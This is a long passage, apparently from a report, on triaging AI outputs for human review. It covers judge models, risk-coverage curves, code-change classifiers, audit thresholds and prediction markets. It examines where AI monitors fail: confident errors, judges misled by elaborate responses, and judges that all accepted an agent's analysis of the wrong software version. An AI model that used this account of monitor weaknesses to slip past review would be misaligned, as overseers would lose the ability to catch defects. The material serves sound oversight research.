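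In selective prediction, a model can decline to answer cases it is unsure about. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the model declines more cases. In triage, accepting an output means the sponsor lets it through without review.

The table shows points on this curve for the model in the running example, which assigns a 30% risk to 1,000 outputs and 2.2% to the other 9,000.

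| Outputs reviewed | Coverage | Defects found | Risk among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 500 | 95% | 150 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 300 | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 322 | 2.2% |

The curve is flat after the first 1,000 reviews because the model can't tell the remaining outputs apart. Random selection would keep the risk at 5% throughout, and a perfect ranking would reduce it to zero after 500 reviews. The share of defects missed equals coverage times risk, divided by the overall defect rate. With 500 reviews, that is 95% × 3.7% ÷ 5%, or 70%, so recall at budget is 30%.

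If people review only the outputs the model is uncertain about, they skip the ones it is confident are defective. Reviewing only the outputs that traders dispute has the same flaw.

Learning to defer also considers whether a person would do better than the model. Suppose one output has a 20% risk of a timing bug that reviewers catch 10% of the time, and another has an 8% risk of a wrong citation that they catch 90% of the time. Reviewing the second output is more useful because it has a 7.2% chance of exposing a defect, compared with 2% for the first. Some methods train one model both to answer and to decide when to hand a case to a person, while others train a separate classifier to make that decision. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, point out that either approach is only as reliable as the trained rule is on new cases.

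*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that decides how many people should look at a case. It predicts how each volunteer moderator of a Reddit forum would rule on a comment, and recommends a panel when it predicts disagreement. In simulations on a large set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller, more realistic set, in which paid workers applied a forum's actual rule, reaching that level of consistency required sending 60% of cases to a panel. The model's choices did better than random assignment on both sets. A review sponsor could use this method to choose which outputs need a second reviewer, but reviewers may disagree about an output that isn't defective.

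### How well judge models find errors

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of accepting confident verdicts. JEV judged which of two responses was better for 1,610 pairs from two public benchmarks. Its choice stood if its confidence was at least 90%, and otherwise GPT-6 decided. GPT-6 received 31.5% of the pairs, which included 85% of JEV's errors. JEV was therefore wrong on about one in four of the pairs it passed on and about one in 50 of those it kept. The combination was right on 93.4% of the pairs and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%.

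A sponsor that can review only 5% of its outputs needs to know how many of the errors are in the outputs with the lowest confidence. In a wider set of 4,850 test items, 214 (4%) had a confidence below 60%. JEV got 96 of these wrong, which was 17% of its roughly 555 errors. Reviewing 214 items chosen at random would have caught 4% of the errors, and a perfect ranking would have caught 39%.

JEV did almost as well as GPT-6 when the answer was visible in the text, as in checking whether a statement matched the supplied evidence. It fell behind by 13 percentage points on code and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer. A cheap judge like JEV may therefore be adequate for checking a customer answer against a policy, but not for tracing what a program does.

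Two other studies tested judge models on harder technical work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026), four models read 517 programs that 15 people had written with AI help during a programming contest. Each model estimated the probability that each program would pass the contest's automatic tests, and 158 programs passed.

The table shows how well each model did. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual acceptance rate. The last column is an estimate of how many of the 500 defects in the running example would be among the top 500 outputs if the same AUC applied there and scores followed bell curves of equal width.

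| Judge model | AUC | Calibration error | Distinct probabilities used | Defects in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.06 | 31 | about 260 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 22 | about 155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.30 | 10 | about 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 11 | about 85 |

All four models are older than today's leading ones, and short contest programs are easier to judge than changes to a large system. But the range is wide enough that a sponsor who chooses the wrong judge could miss more than half of the defects it might have found.

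*SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on security work. An AI agent analyzed whether a flaw in a software library endangered an application that used the library. Judge models then scored each analysis from 0 to 20, using a record of the agent's actions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separated correct from incorrect analyses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78. The next best judge had an AUC of 0.68, and GPT-5.6 Terra had an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing. Barsch and colleagues conclude that only the strongest judges' scores can help people choose which analyses to audit.

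I would treat that ranking of judges as provisional because there were only 54 cases, and the two best judges scored only analyses by their own model, which may have been easier to sort into correct and incorrect. The scores for individual criteria are more useful to a sponsor. Scores for whether an attacker could reach the flaw and whether the evidence supported the conclusion generally predicted correctness. Scores for the agent's procedure, such as whether it produced all the required files, predicted very little.

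### Classifiers for code changes

Meta already triages code changes at scale using its Diff Risk Score, which predicts whether a change will cause an incident in a live product. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. That would be an excellent result for a review queue, but the paper mentions it only as background and doesn't describe how Meta measured it.

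Their study covers the low-risk end of the ranking, where a system called RADAR lets changes skip human review if they also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5%, while changes from trusted automated sources need only be in the safer half. RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. Compared with other changes, those RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

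The changes RADAR selects as safe are much safer than the rest, but since they already looked safe, these figures don't show that skipping human review is harmless. Experts also examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. Learning to defer would save a review in such cases.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used public data on 33,707 pull requests by AI agents to test whether a classifier could predict which fifth would attract the most reviews and comments. Using information available at submission, mainly the size of the change and the types of files, the classifier ranked 69% of these high-effort pull requests in its top 20%. A model given only the descriptions did little better than chance. However, effort is a poor proxy for defects, because reviewers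 can argue at length about style and miss a one-line bug.

### Confident errors

The tests accepted only 40% to 50% of the contest programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro rated more than 85% likely to be accepted. A sponsor can use past verdicts to correct the stated probabilities, but tied scores are harder to fix. Gemini gave exactly 100% to 181 of the 517 programs, so its score couldn't separate the bad programs in that group from the good ones. A second signal, such as another judge's score, would break the ties.

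A judge may perform poorly partly because it lacks information. In an earlier run, the judges saw the contest problem's identifier but not its text. Giving them the text, along with relevant records of each participant's work with AI tools, raised their AUCs by 0.13 to 0.30. A sponsor should therefore give a judge the full requirements for an output before paying for a better judge.

Good writing can also mislead a judge. JEV was wrong on 7.9% of its confident choices when the worse response was the more elaborate one, compared with 1.5% when the better response was. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 99% left 5 errors among 354 accepted pairs, but sent 76% of these difficult pairs to GPT-6. Few review budgets could cover that share, so a sponsor also needs random audits of outputs that the model rates as sound with high confidence.

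A sponsor can also test judges with planted defects, which requires no human reviews. Amin and colleagues took programs that had passed the contest's tests and added one bug to each, such as ending a loop one step early. For comparison, they also made harmless edits. Claude was better than Gemini at telling bugs from harmless edits, although it hadn't been better at predicting contest results. DeepSeek, the best predictor, gave noticeably lower scores after 27 of 180 harmless edits, while Claude did so after 1 of 129. The test shows only whether a judge can detect the types of bugs the sponsor thought to plant.

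### Blind spots that models share

In nine of the security analyses that Barsch and colleagues checked by hand, the agent examined a newer, repaired version of the software instead of the vulnerable version in the assignment, and declared the application safe. The judges accepted this conclusion in all 28 of their reports on these analyses, although in at least two they warned that it might not apply to older versions. Adding more judges of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the judges saw the agent's record but not the original source code.

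A second, stronger model doesn't necessarily help either. On the 2,332 test items where JEV was 100% confident, GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most two of JEV's roughly 50 errors there. Some of those errors were probably mistakes in the answer key, since people who rechecked part of the data found many wrong labels.

The best remedy is evidence from a different source. A simple program could have compared the version number in the assignment with the one the agent examined. For other defects, the sponsor could run tests or collect customer complaints. Random audits then show which mistakes get past every automatic check, and each of those mistakes may suggest a new check.

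### When the work changes

Dao and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on later pull requests from its data set but 0.83 on repositories it wasn't trained on. The AUC of a simpler model that used only the size of the change fell from 0.93 to 0.65. Corrections for overconfidence may not carry over either. When Li and colleagues adjusted JEV's probabilities using a small set of labeled examples, the adjustment improved them on one benchmark and made them worse on two others.

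They recommend choosing a separate confidence threshold for each kind of work, using about 100 labeled examples and allowing for the uncertainty in such a small sample. In their simulations, allowing for uncertainty reduced the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. For rare defects, 100 examples are too few because they would contain only about five defects. Reviewing those examples would cost a sponsor $5,000.

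Gibbs and colleagues instead adjust the threshold continuously. The sponsor first chooses α, the share of defects it is willing to miss. Reviewers check every output whose confidence is below the threshold, plus a random share γ of the others. Each defect they find moves the threshold by an amount that depends on the step size η:

- If the output was below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα.
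- If a random check found the defect, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α) ÷ γ.

With α at 40%, γ at 1% and η at 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.004 in the first case and rises by 0.59 in the second. The rise is larger because a defect found by a 1% check stands for about 100 defects above the threshold. The rises and falls balance when 40% of defects escape review.

This works even if the scores are poor or the work changes, provided that reviewers recognize every defect they see. Poor scores lead to more reviews. But the guarantee takes effect slowly when defects are rare. With these settings, it puts the expected share of missed defects within two percentage points of the target only after 10,000 defects, or 20 periods of the running example. Meeting the target can also exceed a fixed budget. The model in the example needs about 1,000 reviews to miss only 40% of defects, which is twice the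 sponsor's budget.

### Learning only from reviewed outputs

A classifier trained only on reviewed outputs can keep repeating a mistake. If it wrongly gives short code changes low scores, nobody reviews them, so it never gets the verdicts that would correct the scores. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses this problem in settings such as pretrial release, where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. It argues that the usual statistical corrections often can't solve the problem. If a type of output has no chance of review, reweighting the other outputs can't reveal its defect rate.

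Random audits let the sponsor weight verdicts the same way it scales traders' payouts. In the earlier example, reviewers found 130 defects in the 400 top-ranked outputs and four in the 100 random audits. Weighting each audit by 96 gives an estimate of 514 defects among the 10,000 outputs, or about 5%. An unweighted average of the 500 verdicts would give 27%. The sponsor should use the same weights when it trains its classifier.

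However, *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) notes that such estimates become very noisy when the chance of selection is small. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by starting from a model's scores and using audits only to correct them. Suppose the scores imply 250 defects among the 9,600 outputs outside the top group, and 2.8 among the 100 of them that the sponsor audits. If reviewers find four, the estimate becomes 250 + 96 × (4 − 2.8), or about 365. The audits alone would give 384, partly because the sample happened to include slightly riskier outputs than average.

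Even unbiased audits can be slow to reveal a small group of bad outputs. Suppose a new AI vendor supplies 200 outputs, the classifier gives them all a 2% risk, and 20% are actually defective. The 100 random audits would include about two of these outputs and would find at least one defect among them in only about one period in three. If the sponsor reserved 20 of the audits for the new vendor, it would expect to find four defects. Each of the vendor's outputs would then have a 1 in 10 chance of review, and each of the other 9,400 about 1 in 118. Because the sponsor would know these chances, it could still weight every verdict correctly.

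## At equal cost, when does a market improve on a model's ranking?

A market is worth paying for only if it finds more defects than the sponsor would find by spending the same money on extra reviews. This is a harder test than beating the model's accuracy. None of the studies in this section applies it, because none gives the competing methods equal budgets.

### The break-even point

Suppose the sponsor has paid for 500 reviews, and reviewing the 500 outputs the model ranks highest would find 150 defects. If the sponsor then receives extra money, it could review outputs further down the list, or keep to 500 reviews and fund a market to better choose which outputs to review.

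| Extra money | Reviews it would buy | Assumed hit rate | Extra defects found | Defects the market's 500 reviews must beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 40 | 20% | 8 | 158 |
| $20,000 | 400 | 15% | 60 | 210 |

The hit rates are assumptions. The model in the running example gives 1,000 outputs the same 30% risk, so the extra reviews would find 12 or 120 defects. Most real scores decline gradually, so the table uses lower rates.

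In general, the market wins if

extra defects from the market > *h* × (*S* + *R*) ÷ *c*,

where *h* is the hit rate of the next reviews, *S* the subsidy, *R* the cost of running the market and *c* the cost of a review. With a 20% hit rate and $50 reviews, each extra defect costs $250. In the running example, the hit rate drops to 2.2% after the first 1,000 reviews, and each extra defect then costs over $2,200. A market is easiest to justify at that point, when reviewers have used up what the model can tell them.

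The more a market costs to run, the more extra defects it must find to improve on the model's ranking at equal cost. In an article by Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, Sarah Rajtmajer, who builds markets in which software does the trading, calls human-run markets "expensive and slow". If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 16 hours per period on the market, that $1,600 would have bought 32 reviews. A market with a $2,000 subsidy would then have to find more than 14 extra defects instead of 8. Trading during working hours also uses paid employee time. At the $21 per trade estimated for Google, 100 trades cost as much as 42 reviews.

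Delay can cost more than either. If trading lasts a day and each output loses $1 of value by waiting, delaying 10,000 outputs costs $10,000, as much as 200 reviews. The sponsor can avoid most of this cost by sending the highest-scoring outputs to reviewers immediately and trading only on the 1,000 or so nearest the cutoff.

### Which corrections matter

A market that opens at the model's scores pays traders, on average, only for the information they add to those scores. But that information changes recall only when it moves an output across the review cutoff.

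When one output enters the queue, another has to leave, and the expected gain in defects found is the difference between their risks. Suppose traders correctly raise an output from 10% to 60%, and it displaces one with a 20% risk. The sponsor then expects to find 0.4 more defects from that swap. Matching the 8 defects from 40 extra reviews would take 20 such swaps, and matching the 60 defects from 400 reviews would take 150. If the new outputs had a risk of only 30%, matching the 60 defects would take 600 swaps, more than the number of outputs in the queue.

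Useful corrections are cheap. When *b* is $1, traders earn an average of 75 cents for raising that output from 10% to 60%, or about $1.90 per extra defect found. When *b* is $10, the cost is about $19 per extra defect, compared with $250 through extra reviews. At that *b*, the market would break even if about 8% of its subsidy paid for corrections like this one and the rest achieved nothing. But traders may make very few such corrections.

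While the market is running, a sponsor can check whether it improves on the model's ranking. The sponsor already reviews the outputs that traders move into the queue, so it only needs to pay for extra reviews of some that they push out. If the two groups have similar defect rates, the market is rearranging the queue without improving it.

### Markets against simple formulas

In *Prediction Without Markets*, Sharad Goel and three colleagues at Yahoo compared markets with deliberately simple alternatives for sports and films. For American football, they used 7,152 games and the Las Vegas betting market. Their formula for the home team's chance of winning was

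0.58 + (*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ) ÷ 2,

where 0.58 is the usual home-team win rate and *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and away teams won. After conversion to a forecast of the score difference, the formula's error was only 3% larger than the market's. The average forecast from an online contest was 1% worse than the market.

For 19,633 baseball games, the market and a similar formula had the same error to two decimal places. For the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films, a formula based on the number of cinema screens and web searches had a 6% larger error than the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market.

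These margins understate how useful the markets were for ranking, because much of a game's result is luck, which no forecast can predict. The paper also measures how much actual win rates varied between games with different forecasts. By this measure, the Las Vegas market explained roughly 12% of the variation in who won at football, compared with 8% for the formula. Reviewers' verdicts should depend less on luck, so good information could improve a ranking of AI outputs by more. But few review markets could attract as much betting as Las Vegas, where gamblers bet over $1.1 billion on football in 2008.

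Formulas have also done well at predicting scientific replications. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) first estimated how large true effects tend to be in a field, allowing for journals' preference for significant results. They then used that estimate and a finding's *p*-value to calculate its chance of replicating. They compared their forecasts with market prices for 70 replications using the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

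| Field | Market's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Average of the three | 0.220 | 0.216 |

The overall difference is tiny, and the market was better in social science. Part of the market's error comes from the optimism described earlier, which doesn't affect its ranking. Still, the traders could read the papers and consult colleagues, while the formula used only published statistics.

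Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a model on 131 replications. On new replications, it predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, with an AUC of 0.73. Markets on 104 replications were right 73% of the time, with the same AUC. The model and the markets performed about equally well, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of replications were different.

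Two equally accurate methods can still improve on each other if they make different mistakes, as Ford's experts and traders did. Marcoci and colleagues report a direct test, a market on COVID-19 preprints seeded with opening prices based on the original *p*-values. Across 29 replications, the opening prices were on the right side of 50% in 76% of cases and the closing prices in 69%. The correlation between prices and outcomes fell from 0.47 to 0.41. The drop from 76% to 69% is only two findings and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the trading helped.

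The best evidence in favor of markets comes from busy public ones. *The Copier Line* compares 527 entries in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, with public market prices on the same questions. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. These markets had far more traders than a contract on one code change would attract, so they show what a market can add to a model when many people have reason to correct it.

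### Markets of bots and people

A sponsor could also let software do most of the trading and invite people to correct it. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) simulated this for scientific replications. Each bot represents a past study and buys contracts only on papers that resemble it on 41 features, such as *p*-values and the number of authors. Training keeps the bots that make money and creates variations on them. The bots trade through a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

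With the best settings, the market was right 79% of the time, but it gave a forecast for only 36% of findings. No bot recognized the remaining findings well enough to trade on them. The simulation then added one outsider for every 1,000 bots. An outsider who always knew the answer raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect, from 0.65–0.84 to 0.88–0.94, depending on the settings. An outsider who was always wrong lowered it to about 0.33. These results are outer limits, since real people are neither always right nor always wrong. Only about 20 to 45 of the 1,080 bots traded in a typical market, so a single persistent trader had great influence.

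In the first live test, *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) had 33 graduate students trade alongside bots on 12 findings. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.497, compared with 0.552 for bots alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. A constant price of 50 cents would have had a gap of 0.5. Paying participants an average of $42.62 each came to about $117 per finding, more than twice the cost of a review in the running example.

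The 2026 study by Chakravorti and colleagues involved 97 researchers and 30 findings, 13 of which failed to replicate. Its published prices let us compare the two kinds of market as triage tools by counting the failures among the ten findings with the lowest prices.

| | Bots alone | Bots and people |
|---|---|---|
| Price on the right side of 50% | 17 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Average gap between price and outcome | 0.470 | 0.454 |
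| Failures among the ten lowest prices | 5 | 5 |

A random choice of ten would have included about four failures. People reduced the average error slightly, but a reviewer who could check only ten findings would have found no more failures with their help. A review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, points out that the bots' prices had predicted that every finding would replicate. The researchers therefore had plenty to correct.

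Bots may also have held back good traders. In psychology, people trading without bots had an average error of 0.378, compared with 0.523 when bots took part, though the comparison covers only five findings. According to the Center for Open Science, one of the three automated systems that did poorly in the SCORE program was also a bot market. Current language models would probably trade better than these bots, which could not understand a paper's argument.

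### Cheaper ways to get the same information

The simplest alternative is a "flag this" button with a reward. Suppose the sponsor reviews every flagged output, pays the person who flagged it $20 if the reviewer finds a defect, and charges them $5 if not. Someone who thinks an output is defective with probability *p* expects to earn 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* exceeds 20%. The sponsor can set the two amounts so that people flag only outputs riskier than the next one in the queue.

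If half of the flags are right, each flag costs the sponsor an average of $57.50, including the review, so each defect found costs $115. That is less than half of the $250 it would pay to find one through extra reviews. The sponsor doesn't need random audits to settle the rewards, because it reviews everything people flag. It should still bar authors from earning rewards on their own work.

A market can do better when several people each know a little. Suppose three people have independent evidence about an output with a 5% risk, and each piece triples the odds of a defect. Alone, each person would put the risk at about 14% and not press the button. Together, their evidence implies a risk of 59%. In a market, each could raise the price a little further, though each would earn only a small reward for doing so.

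Adding a second model is cheaper still. At the price given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, scoring all 10,000 outputs costs $122, about as much as 2.4 reviews. The second model would cover its cost by finding one extra defect every two periods. Even if long code changes made it ten times as expensive, it would have to find only about five extra defects per period. The sponsor can use past verdicts to weight the models, and a second model that repeats the first one's mistakes will get little weight.

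A contest for the best scoring model costs more at first, but the sponsor can keep using the winner. The *Predicting Replicability Challenge* offered $33,750 in prizes for its second round. The third offered $16,875, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. Spread over 20 review periods, the smaller prize total would pay for about 17 reviews per period, which would find three or four defects at a 20% hit rate. The sponsor would also have to pay to run the contest, and to repeat it if the work changed much.

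No team beat a constant forecast of 50% in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, after the organizers had released the first round's results for training. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* provides data for judging how useful the scores would be for triage. Among the fifth of findings that the models rated least likely to replicate, about 67% failed in the second round, compared with 45% of all findings. In the third round, the figures were 71% and 54%. These figures use each team's most accurate set of predictions, selected after the results were known, so they somewhat overstate the models' accuracy.

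Deep Funding ran both a contest and a market but scored them differently, so it can't show which was better value.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair experiment would use the same outputs to test five ways of choosing what to review:

- Draw outputs by lot.
- Follow the model's score.
- Show the score to forecasters, pay them by a scoring rule, and follow their combined forecast.
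- Run a market that opens every contract at the overall defect rate.
- Run a market that opens each contract at the model's score.

Each method would get the same total budget, for example $2.50 per output, to cover reviews, subsidy, payments, computing and staff time. Using the model's ranking would leave nearly all of that budget for reviews, while the markets would fund fewer reviews because they would also have to spend money on the subsidy and payments.

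Reviewers would check every output, and the experimenters would keep the verdicts hidden until all five methods had selected outputs for review. The experimenters could then use the same verdicts to look up what each method's reviews would have found. They could also see every defect that a method missed, which was not possible in the decision market run by Holzmeister and colleagues.

To keep the test realistic, the experimenters should also randomly assign each participant to one method, so that nobody carries information from one method to another. They should settle bets only on outputs that the market's own rules would have sent to review or audit. Otherwise traders would have an easier task than in a working review market, where most contracts never settle.

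The main comparison is between the model's score and the market that opens at that score. Only defects that one method finds and the other misses can separate them. Suppose the market finds 10% of all defects that the model's queue misses, and misses 4% that the model's queue finds. Its recall might then be 36%, compared with 30% for the model. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

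7.84 × (0.10 + 0.04) ÷ (0.10 − 0.04)² ≈ 305 defects.

At a 5% defect rate, that means 6,100 outputs and $305,000 in reviews. The methods should share one set of outputs, because giving each its own set would require about 960 defects per method. Detecting a smaller gain, with the two shares at 8% and 5%, would take about 1,130 defects, or 22,600 outputs.

The calculation assumes that each defect is independent evidence, but many defects share a cause, and one group of traders may be unusually good or bad. The experimenters should therefore plan for a larger sample and split it into perhaps a dozen batches, each with different traders.

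They could reduce the cost by reviewing only the outputs that at least one method selected, since the others add nothing to any method's total. With 6,100 outputs, each method's budget would cover at most 305 reviews, so the five methods together would need at most 1,525 verdicts, costing about $76,000. The same approach would reduce the cost of the larger experiment, with 22,600 outputs, to about $283,000. The outputs chosen at random would provide a rough estimate of how many defects all the methods missed.

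A pilot could cost even less if it used programs with hidden automatic tests, like those from the programming contest described earlier. Running the tests would cost almost nothing, so the sponsor could learn whether traders improve on a model's score before paying for human reviews. The sponsor would still need the full experiment for defects that only a person can recognize.
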